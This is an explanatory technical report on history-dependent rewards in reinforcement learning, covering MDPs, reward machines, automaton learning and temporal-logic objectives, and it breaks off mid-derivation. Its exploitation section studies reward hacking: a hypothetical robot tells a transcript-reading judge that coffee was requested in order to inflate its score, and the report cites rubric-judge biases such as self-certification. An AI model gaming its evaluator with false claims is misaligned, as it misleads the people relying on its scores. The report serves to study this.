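# History-dependent scores from learned evaluators and how reinforcement learners exploit them

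## What does it mean for a score to depend on history?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. In a video game or a simulated maze, programmers write the rule that produces the reward. It is hard to write such a rule for some tasks, such as answering an open question or folding a towel, so developers often train a second model, called a learned evaluator, and use its output as the reward. A learned evaluator is called a judge if it is a language or vision-language model that scores behaviour on request.

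Many learned evaluators score a whole conversation, a complete solution or a full video of a robot. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes a simpler reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

### The standard model

The theory's basic object is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a list of six parts, (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, and I gives the probability of each starting state. R is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

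A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. "State" here means the information that the policy conditions on when it chooses, which may be far less than the full condition of the world. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds about 0.73 to the return. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, and training searches for a policy with a high J. Many tasks consist of episodes, which are separate runs that each end, such as single games of chess.

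What makes the process "Markov" is a condition on memory. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, puts it this way: the probabilities of the next state and reward depend on the present state and action and, given those two, on nothing earlier. A great deal rests on this. It allows the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state, v*, in terms of the states that can follow it:

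v*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v*(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since R depends only on s and a, a learner can keep one number for each state-action pair and update it at every visit, regardless of the route it took to that state. At least one optimal policy then depends only on the current state. If two routes to the same state earn different rewards for the same action, the learner's single number becomes an average of the two.

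### Rewards on whole histories

Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and has not yet received it. Suppose the robot makes one round per episode. It starts in the kitchen, where a lamp shows whether someone is asking for coffee, which happens in half of all episodes. It fills a cup and drives to the desk, where its only choice is whether to hand the cup over or take it back. Handing it over scores 1 if there was a request and −0.2 if not. Taking it back scores 0. The robot's state consists of its location, whether it holds a cup, and the lamp, which goes dark once the robot leaves the kitchen.

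| | State in the kitchen | State at the desk | Score for handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | no cup, lamp on | cup, lamp off | 1 |
| Second history | no cup, lamp off | cup, lamp off | −0.2 |

In both histories the robot reaches the same state and takes the same action, but the scores differ. No function of the current state and action can reproduce both scores, so the score is non-Markovian. A policy that depends only on the state at the desk must treat the two cases alike. Its value (with no discounting) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 if it always hands over the cup, and 0 if it never does. A policy that could also use the history would hand over the cup only after a request, for a value of 0.5.

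Gaon and Brafman point out that a learner in this position may settle on always making coffee or never making it, depending on how common requests are and how much the coffee costs. With the scores above, the switch between the two comes at one request in six episodes, because handing over the cup loses points on average when requests are rarer than that.

The formal study of such rewards began in decision-theoretic planning, the field that computes good policies from a known model. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. In its simplest form, given by Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), a decision process with non-Markovian rewards is an MDP except that its reward function takes a finite sequence of states as input. After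 the process passes through s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ, the reward is R(s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ). Gaon and Brafman also include actions in the function's input. A policy then becomes a map from histories to actions.

In this definition only the reward depends on history. The transitions are still Markovian, as they are for the coffee robot, whose next position depends on its current one. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) also lets the next observation depend on everything that came before. In its chatbot example, a user's "yes" makes sense only given the earlier turns, and the reward is the user's satisfaction, which depends on the whole conversation.

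Ordinary tasks of this kind are easy to find. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that should ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and should lose reward if the patient takes a second pill too soon. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) mentions rewarding an agent for reaching a goal within k steps of a request. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that such tasks may be more common in practice than Markovian ones.

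A reward function that can depend on history in any way is of little practical use, since there are infinitely many histories to assign rewards to. Gaon and Brafman therefore consider only rewards that a finite automaton can track. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read events and output rewards, have the same restriction.

### The Markov property depends on the choice of state

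Sutton and Barto call the Markov property a "restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". For example, if we add one bit to the coffee robot's state to record whether a request is outstanding, the two rows of the table no longer end in the same state. The score is then Markovian, although the office, the coffee and the scoring rule have not changed. Adding such a record to the state is called history-state augmentation.

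Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a process with two states, s₀ and s₁, that gives a reward only the first time it reaches s₁. Its Markovian equivalent has four states: s₀ before the first arrival, s₁ at the first arrival, and s₀ and s₁ afterwards. Only s₁ at the first arrival carries a reward. To be equivalent, the larger process must start in the corresponding state, offer the same actions with the same transition probabilities, and give the same reward as the original along every feasible sequence. Any policy for the larger process then translates into a history-dependent policy for the original with the same value, so solving the larger process also solves the original.

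The crudest way to augment the state is to include the entire history. Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, prove that Markovian and non-Markovian decision processes are equivalent once the entire history serves as the state. Kar and colleagues similarly observe that a learner that carries a running summary of the past loses nothing if the summary can store the complete history. But the history grows with every step, and long histories rarely recur. A learner that kept a separate number for each history would almost never use the same one twice, so it has to generalise from similar histories.

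Most language models already take the whole visible history as their state. In the usual formalisation, set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt together with every token (word or word fragment) written so far, and the action is the next token. A score R(x, y) for the complete response y to prompt x becomes the reward for the final token, and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. By then the state and the final action together contain the full text. A score based on that text is therefore formally Markovian for the model that wrote it, even if it depends heavily on something in the first line.

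The same holds for agents, language models that act over many steps by calling tools or operating a computer, as long as they keep their complete record of observations and actions in view. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) call this record sufficient by construction and ask how much of it an agent needs. They searched for short programs that update a compact state after each observation, and tested them in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based simulations of household and science tasks. The best programs cut the model's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld. Success changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there was no detectable loss.

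That is a weaker standard than the one Thiébaux and colleagues set. Chittepu and colleagues require the agent to keep succeeding about as often as before, whereas a Markovian score requires the state to determine the score of every trajectory. An agent can do well using a short state that omits something a judge of the full transcript would reward or penalise.

For a language model, then, the property fails when the score depends on earlier events that are missing from the model's context. This can happen when the context is shortened. In the training method of *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the agent replaces most of its history with a summary when space runs out (context compaction), but a single reward still covers the whole run.

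The judge may also have memory or information that the learner lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) treats what an evaluator can see as a design choice separate from the choice of evaluator. Two familiar options are to give the judge a reference solution or a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a rubric set-up for open-ended tasks in which the judge receives the query, the response and one criterion at a time from a list written for that query. The judge answers true or false for each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of the answers.

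Hidden information of this sort does not always make a score non-Markovian. If the rubric depends only on the query, the same query and response have the same probability of receiving each score every time, and the learner can discover by trial which responses score well. But the score can be non-Markovian if the hidden information depends on earlier events. A judge that remembers previous submissions, or reads a log of actions no longer in the learner's context, can give different scores to the same action in what appears to the learner to be the same state.

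### Exploitation

This report also covers evaluators that read a history the learner can see too, because the same exploits occur there. Defining an exploit requires both the score and the intended value, which is what the designers want, measured separately from the evaluator. The two can differ. In a simple example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game.

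Skalse and colleagues make the comparison precise. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy under the evaluator's score and J₂(π) its value under the reward the designers intend. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, though the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the robot earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

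A pair of rewards is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise J₁ while lowering J₂. Once the set includes every randomised policy, nearly all pairs are hackable. Exploitation happens in training or use, when the learner moves to behaviour that raises J₁ while J₂ falls or stays level, though Skalse and colleagues would not count the level case as hacking. J₁ and J₂ are both averages over trajectories, so the same comparison works when the score depends on history.

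Now suppose the office replaces the coffee robot's scoring rule with a judge that reads a transcript of each round, including anything the robot says. The judge gives a delivery a score of 1 if the lamp was on or if the robot says that someone asked for coffee. All other outcomes score as before.

| Policy | Judge's score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the cup only after a request | 0.5 | 0.5 |
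| Always hand it over, in silence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always hand it over and say that someone asked for it | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Moving from the first policy to the third doubles the score but lowers the intended value, which is exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to split such a score into the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise, and attributes reward hacking to training pressure that builds up on the bias. One bias it lists is self-certification, in which a response includes assurances of its own quality. In the third row, the true reward contributes 0.4 to the score and the bias contributes 0.6.

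The table also shows two problems that are easy to confuse. The silent robot in the second row may be unable to see what its score depends on. It does the best it can without a record of the lamp, and its score measures its work accurately. The talking robot in the third row may have a perfect record of every request, but its evaluator rewards the wrong histories. Someone who watched only the deliveries could not tell the two robots apart, since both bring coffee every time and both are worth 0.4 to the office.

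## How does a reward machine make a history-dependent task learnable?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current state and action makes the intended behaviour score best. A designer therefore cannot always avoid history by choosing a different reward.

One of their examples has two states, both of which the agent visits, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent should use each action in exactly one state, so two policies are acceptable: a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second, or the reverse. Suppose a Markovian reward makes both policies optimal. Then both actions are optimal in each state, since one policy picks a₁ there and the other picks a₂. A policy that uses a₁ in both states is therefore also optimal, which the designer wanted to rule out. If the state also recorded the action taken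 in the other state, a reward of 1 for choosing differently would express the task.

Tasks that no Markovian reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, and in nearly every setting Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that this limit applies to rewards defined on the environment's own states. A richer state can therefore remove it.

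In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues observed that suitable state spaces are hard to build by hand, and they automated the work. In their method, the designer assigns values to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and an algorithm constructs an equivalent MDP with Markovian rewards. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) instead have the designer write the reward as a small finite-state machine, whose current state is the record of past events that the learner needs.

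### The machine

A reward machine works with a set P of event symbols, such as "request" or "handover". It has five parts, (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ):

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next machine state when the machine is in u and the events in the set σ have just happened.
- δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward for that step.

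A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), takes one step in the environment and returns the set of events that occurred in it. This is the "simple" version of the machine. In the general version, δᵣ returns a reward function of s, a and s′, which is useful when the reward also includes, for example, a penalty for the force a robot applies to its joints. A Markovian reward needs only a one-state machine.

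The reward machine for the coffee robot in the previous section needs two states and a terminal one. The labelling function returns "request" if the robot leaves the kitchen while the lamp is on, "handover" if it hands over the cup at the desk, and "return" if it takes the cup back.

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no request) | request | 0 | u₁ |
| u₀ (no request) | handover | −0.2 | end |
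| u₀ (no request) | return | 0 | end |
| u₁ (request outstanding) | handover | 1 | end |
| u₁ (request outstanding) | return | 0 | end |

If none of the listed events happens, the machine stays where it is and outputs 0.

In one episode, the lamp is on and the machine starts in u₀. The robot fills a cup and drives to the desk, the labelling function returns {request}, and the machine outputs 0 and moves to u₁. The robot then hands over the cup, the labelling function returns {handover}, and the machine outputs 1 and stops. In another episode, the lamp is off. The labelling function returns an empty set for the drive to the desk, so the machine is still in u₀ when the robot arrives, and it outputs −0.2 when the robot hands over the cup. The robot's state and action are the same in both episodes, as before, but the machine state now differs.

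### The product of environment and machine

To make use of this difference, the learner's state has to include the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues form a new MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Its transition probabilities T′ and rewards R′ are

T′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

R′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

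The right-hand side depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state, so the reward is Markovian in the product. Averaging over the possible next states gives a reward of the form R(s, a). The machine adds no randomness, since u and the events determine u′.

A policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, as with the equivalent processes in the previous section. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) conclude from this, for a similar machine, that an optimal policy needs no more memory than the machine state, however long the history grows.

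Standard algorithms now apply. Q-learning, one of the oldest, keeps an estimate q of the return that follows each action in each state. On the product, it keeps one estimate for each combination of environment state, machine state and action, and after every step it makes the update

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. At the end of an episode there is no next state, so the target is just r.

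With α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the estimate for (desk, u₁, hand over) rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three handovers after a request, approaching 1. The estimate for (desk, u₀, hand over) falls to −0.1, −0.15 and −0.175 over three handovers without a request, approaching −0.2. The robot therefore learns to hand over the cup in u₁ and take it back in u₀, which raises the value of its policy from 0.4 to 0.5.

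### One experience updates every machine state

The product makes the reward Markovian, but it also multiplies the number of estimates to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues recover much of the loss by using the fact that the learner can read the machine. After a real step from s to s′, the learner goes through every machine state ū in U and asks what the reward and the next machine state would have been if the machine had been in ū. It then makes the Q-learning update for each of these imagined experiences

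(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)))

as well as for the real one. They call the method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. Suppose the coffee robot hands over a cup that nobody requested. It receives −0.2 and updates its estimate for u₀. The machine also shows that the same handover would have earned 1 in u₁, so the robot updates that estimate too, and can learn what to do with a request before it has delivered on one. The imagined experiences are sound because the environment's next state depends only on s and a, whatever state the machine is in. In the tabular case, CRM with Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if the learner keeps visiting every state and action.

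CRM helped greatly in experiments. In a simulated office with four delivery and patrol tasks, it learned to solve all four optimally over 60 runs, and it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning on the product. In a harder test, a simulated running robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two locations. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without CRM, the same learning algorithm also had the machine state but was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation. A Markovian reward can still be rare, and a learner that almost never completes a lap has little to learn from.

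CRM takes more computation, since each step requires one update per machine state. It also helps little when the imagined experiences contain no reward. In a second running task, which gave a reward only at the last of a chain of checkpoints, CRM reached the end in some runs but not reliably. A hierarchical method did better there. It trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, so the robot gets a signal at every checkpoint. But each policy is trained to reach its own goal quickly, and in the office task the method settled on using the nearest coffee machine even when another was on a shorter route overall.

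The machine can also supply intermediate rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute v(u), the best return available from machine state u if the agent could choose events freely, and define a potential Φ(u) = −v(u), with Φ = 0 at the end of the episode. Each step then earns an extra γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). In their task of bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, with γ = 0.9, the agent earns an extra 0.09 for each step it spends without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and gives an extra 0.9 without coffee or 1.0 with it. This does not make breaking decorations a better policy, because the intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted sum of the extra rewards. That sum is 0.9 from the start for every possible trajectory, including one that waits forever, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The extra rewards sped up Q-learning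 and CRM in the grid worlds but not in the tasks with continuous states.

### Learning the machine

In the cases so far, a designer wrote the reward machine. A learned evaluator doesn't come with one, so anyone who wants a machine for it has to infer it from the evaluator's scores.

Gaon and Brafman look for an automaton that accepts exactly those histories that earned the reward, then run reinforcement learning on the product of that automaton and the environment. One algorithm they use is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query to a teacher: whether a given sequence belongs to the target set, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample. For a robot, the environment has to serve as the teacher. The robot tries to act out the sequence until it succeeds, then checks whether it receives a reward.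 It accepts a proposed automaton until an episode contradicts it. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* uses the same scheme for machines with numerical rewards, and lets the agent plan the actions most likely to produce the sequence it needs. Gaon and Brafman also tested EDSM, which works without queries. It arranges all recorded episodes in a tree and merges states as long as no rewarded history ends up in the same state as an unrewarded one.

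They proved that the L* version converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can describe the reward and the learner keeps trying every action, but their experiments show that this can be slow. A robot moved around a five-by-five grid with two stains to clean and two pieces of fruit to collect, and its moves went as intended 60% of the time. When picking fruit was rewarded only after the robot had cleaned both stains, a learner that had the correct automaton from the start needed about 2 million steps. The EDSM version, combined with a learning algorithm that explores systematically, came close to the best policy after about 8 million. The L* version failed because the robot could rarely reproduce the sequences it had to test, and the automaton grew large and became specific to one map. L* did better than EDSM when the reward required two moves to the right just before picking fruit.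 It led to the best policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one.

These methods assume that the same history always earns the same reward. If two episodes with identical events earn 0.95 and 1, no ordinary reward machine is consistent with both. If the rewards are noisy but no identical episodes earn different rewards, the algorithm finds a machine, but one with many extra states that fit only the noise. A judge that scores the same transcript slightly differently each time would cause these problems.

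In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Their algorithm assumes a known bound on the noise. It collects the episodes that contradict its current machine and searches for the smallest machine whose average rewards match every reward in those episodes to within that bound. When a new episode contradicts the machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages, and builds a new machine only if that fails. It converges to an optimal policy as long as the noise in one reward does not hide another reward with a different average. For example, a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 would be hidden by one that varies between 0 and 1.

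The experiments used two simulated worlds, with ten runs per method. In the first, an agent had to find equipment, dig up ore and carry it to a market where prices varied. The new algorithm reached the best policy sooner than a baseline that replayed each contradictory episode 20 times and averaged the results. An older algorithm for noise-free rewards ran out of time as it inferred ever larger machines. The second world was a farming cycle in which the same sequence of events rarely occurred twice. The baseline stalled there even though it needed only five repetitions, while the new algorithm still found the best policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well in both worlds.

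People find it easier to say which of two sequences is better than to score either one, so the available signal is sometimes a comparison. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, adapt L* to this case. Their algorithm fills its table with unknowns, treats each comparison as an equation or inequality between two of them, and uses a constraint solver to find values that fit. For a machine with n states and k possible outputs, it needs at most n + k − 1 proposals before it arrives at the correct one. Besides answering comparisons, the teacher must give the correct value for the counterexample whenever a proposal is wrong. The teacher's ranking must also be consistent, which was easy to ensure in the tests on 14 simulated tasks because a program with the true machine answered every question.

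Unlike the methods for noisy rewards and preferences described here, *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) does not need event labels. Its method finds reward conflicts, which are pairs of steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. The coffee robot would produce a conflict after handing over a cup both with and without a request. An integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then assigns a machine state to every recorded step so that no conflict remains. It starts with two machine states, adds more only if needed, and minimises the number of steps that trigger a change of state. The coffee robot would need only one trigger, leaving the kitchen with the lamp on.

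In the simulated office, this method produced optimal behaviour on all four tasks, with an average solving time of about 0.1 seconds for the easiest and 12,000 seconds for the hardest. Solving was much faster when the agent received rewards along the way. A task about cooking and eating breakfast took 4.4 seconds on average with a reward at each stage, and 1,103 seconds with only the total at the end. A longer version that also included washing up took 154 seconds with a reward at each stage, but with only the total at the end, the method had found no stable solution after more than 27 hours. Early rewards give clues to the state of the machine. A judge that gives one score for a whole conversation provides no such clues, so learning from it is one of the hard cases. The method also assumes noise-free rewards and a finite list of states and actions, and neither assumption holds for a language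 model's conversations with a judge.

### Finite memory, growth and labels

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it cannot, for example, count how often the agent has reached a state. A machine with six states could track up to five outstanding coffee requests, but no finite number of states is enough if requests can pile up without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to reward machines for such tasks.

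Even a finite record can become very large, because the product has up to |S| × |U| states and |U| grows quickly when events can happen in any order. A machine for delivering both coffee and mail needs four states before the end: neither collected, only coffee, only mail, and both. A machine for ten separate errands in any order needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. CRM would then make 1,024 updates for each real step. Neural networks can share what they learn across machine states, but someone still has to write or infer the machine. Gaon and Brafman counted any automaton with more than 20 states as a failure and restarted the search with shorter episodes.

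The machine also depends on its labels. Suppose the coffee robot's detector misses one request in ten. In those rounds the machine stays in u₀, a welcome cup of coffee scores −0.2, and the robot learns to take it back. If the detector mistakes a reflection for the lamp, the machine moves to u₁ and gives a reward of 1 for coffee that nobody wanted. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses how to infer a machine from unreliable labels. But in both coffee examples the error is in the score, not in the robot's record. If the robot finds a way to cause reflections in the kitchen, the machine will reward those as well.

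## What goes wrong when a temporal-logic task is turned into a reward?

Choosing a reward for every transition of a reward machine is error-prone, and designers often find it easier to state the task itself. They can write it as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language engineers first used to specify how computer systems should behave, and let software build the machine. But the resulting reward can favour a policy that fails the task, even if the formula is right, the event labels are accurate and the learner has a complete record of the past.

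### Three instructions as formulas

A temporal-logic formula combines propositions, which are true or false at each step, with operators about time. F p ("eventually") means p is true now or at some later step. G p ("always") means p is true from now on, and X p ("next") means p is true at the next step. The formula p U q ("until") means q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before then. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "implies".

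| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bring coffee to the desk at some point | F coffee |
| Stay out of the meeting room until the meeting is over | ¬enter U over |
| Whenever someone asks for coffee, bring it | G (request → F coffee) |

Operators can be nested. G F goal means that at every step there must be a visit to the goal now or later, so the goal must be visited infinitely often. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the example of a pendulum that should swing up and then stay up, which is written F G up.

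Standard LTL describes histories that never end. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a version for finite histories, LTLf, because its episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. LTLf keeps the same symbols, but "later" now means "before the episode ends". X p is therefore false at the last step, and a request at the last step breaks the third instruction unless the coffee arrives in that same step. The meaning of G F goal changes most, because "eventually" can only mean "now" at the last step, so the formula is true exactly when the episode ends at the goal. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that reaches the goal only on the last step satisfies the finite version.

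### From formula to reward

The next step is to turn the formula into an automaton. One way is to work out what task remains at each point. For the third instruction, the remaining task at the start is the formula itself. After a request without coffee, it is F coffee together with the original formula. Further requests add nothing, and a delivery leaves only the original formula. Bacchiani calls this rewriting progression. Only two remaining tasks occur, so the automaton needs two states.

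| State | Event | Next state | Accepting transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | request without coffee | Coffee owed | no |
| Nothing owed | anything else | Nothing owed | yes |
| Coffee owed | coffee | Nothing owed | yes |
| Coffee owed | no coffee | Coffee owed | no |

An infinite history satisfies the formula if it produces infinitely many accepting transitions. An automaton with this rule is called a Büchi automaton. If the robot never answers a request, the automaton stays in "coffee owed" and the accepting transitions stop.

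Some formulas, including F G up, have no deterministic automaton of this kind. The usual solution is an automaton that can jump once, at any step, into a part that accepts only if the pendulum never falls again. The jump is an extra action, and the learner decides when to take it.

The automaton then runs alongside the environment like a reward machine, and its state becomes part of the learner's state. The simplest reward is 1 for each accepting transition and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can maximise it.

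### How discounting rewards failure

For G F goal, the automaton has a single state and makes an accepting transition at each visit to the goal, so the reward is 1 per visit. Suppose that policy A visits the goal on each of the first five steps and then falls into a trap that it cannot leave. Policy B visits the goal on every tenth step forever. Only B does the task. With discount factor γ, their returns are

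A: 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴

B: γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

| Policy | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.99 | Satisfies G F goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.10 | 4.90 | no |
| B | 0.59 | 9.55 | yes |

With a discount of 0.9, the learner prefers A because the reward is higher for the wrong history. A longer record of the past would not help, since the learner's state already contains everything the score depends on.

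The ranking of A and B reverses at a discount of about 0.981, so a designer who knew these numbers could choose a higher discount. In an unknown environment, no discount below 1 guarantees that B ranks above A. If B needs 20 steps per round instead of ten, it earns only 4.54 with a discount of 0.99, and A again has the higher return. For any discount below 1, a long enough round brings B's return arbitrarily close to zero, while A earns at least 1 from its first visit.

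Redesigning the reward cannot remove the problem as long as the reward is discounted. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider translating a formula into a reward without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that no translation into discounted rewards can guarantee, whatever those probabilities are, that every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. This is true even for F goal.

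Their proof uses a choice between two actions. One usually reaches the goal at once but sometimes leads to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting room. If the room has no exit, the first action must have a higher expected return by some margin. Now suppose the room has an exit to the goal that opens very rarely. Waiting is then the better choice, because it eventually reaches the goal with certainty. But the early steps are almost the same as without an exit, and discounting makes the later ones count for very little, so the first action still has the higher return. For example, suppose reaching the goal earns 1, the discount is 0.99, the first action succeeds 90% of the time, and the exit opens with a 1% chance per step. The first action then has an expected return of 0.90, and waiting has about 0.50. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

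Averaging the reward per step ranks A and B correctly, since A averages 0 and B averages 0.1. But the average still favors policies that produce accepting transitions more often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of producing them at every step and a 50% chance of producing none. The second policy has the higher expected average, 0.5 against 0.1, even though it satisfies the formula only with probability 0.5 and the first always satisfies it.

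### Rewards that keep the task intact

Hahn and colleagues (2018) also found an error in the method Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014, which was the first to translate LTL into rewards for learners without a model of the environment. When a formula can be satisfied in several ways, the method rewards only one of them. In the counterexample, a robot may settle in either of two good cells but must never enter a bad one. Its first move takes it to one of the good cells at random, and it should then stay there. If only one of the good cells earns reward, a robot that lands in the other moves on and risks entering the bad cell. When both directions are equally likely, the robot satisfies the formula in two thirds of episodes, whereas staying in the first good cell it reached would satisfy it in all of them.

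To fix this, Hahn and colleagues add a new target state. Each accepting transition leads to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as normal. The learner maximises its probability of ever reaching the target, without discounting. Policy A takes five accepting transitions, so it reaches the target with probability 1 − ζ⁵, which is 0.41 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.05 for ζ = 0.99. Policy B takes infinitely many and reaches the target with probability 1, so it scores higher than A for every ζ.

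If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ works. Otherwise, ζ must be above a threshold. Suppose an obstacle permanently blocks B before its first visit in 70% of episodes. B then reaches the target with probability 0.3, which is less than A's 0.41 for ζ = 0.9 but more than A's 0.05 for ζ = 0.99. Alur and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice people just choose a large value.

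A large ζ makes the reward rare. With ζ = 0.99, the learner needs 100 accepting transitions on average to reach the target. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a reward at every accepting transition and applies the discount only after a reward. The rewards are then 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, however long the gaps between them. With ζ = 0.9, A still earns 4.10, but B now earns 10 instead of 0.59 because the gaps no longer reduce its return. The paper proves that this return always equals the chance of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so the two methods rank policies identically.

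Even so, a learner may not find the better policy in practice. A 2018 experiment resembles the choice between A and B. One chain of states has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a loop without any, while the other has none until it reaches an accepting loop. In theory, the second chain is better for every ζ. But with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning rated the chains equally when ζ was low, and the resulting policy mixed the two and satisfied the formula only half the time. Q-learning chose the second chain only when ζ was high enough.

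*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives a faithful translation into average rewards. It uses a reward machine that also records which transitions the learner has seen in the environment. When these transitions contain a loop that would satisfy the formula if repeated forever, the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the learner keeps to that loop. A loop with one accepting visit every ten steps then earns as much as a loop with one at every step. However, the machine can grow exponentially.

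### What a learner can guarantee

A faithful reward still has to be learnable. The usual standard is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, after N samples, the learned policy's value is within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner must be able to work out N in advance from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee across all environments if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Bring coffee within 20 steps" is finitary, but none of the three formulas in the first table are.

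Their argument can be told with two levers. In one environment, each pull of the red lever opens a door to the goal with probability p, and each pull of the blue lever drops the robot into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In a second environment the levers are swapped. In both, a robot that knew the right lever could pull it until the door opened and would succeed with certainty. But until something happens, the robot has no evidence about which environment it is in, and can only guess. This leads to the lower bound

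N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

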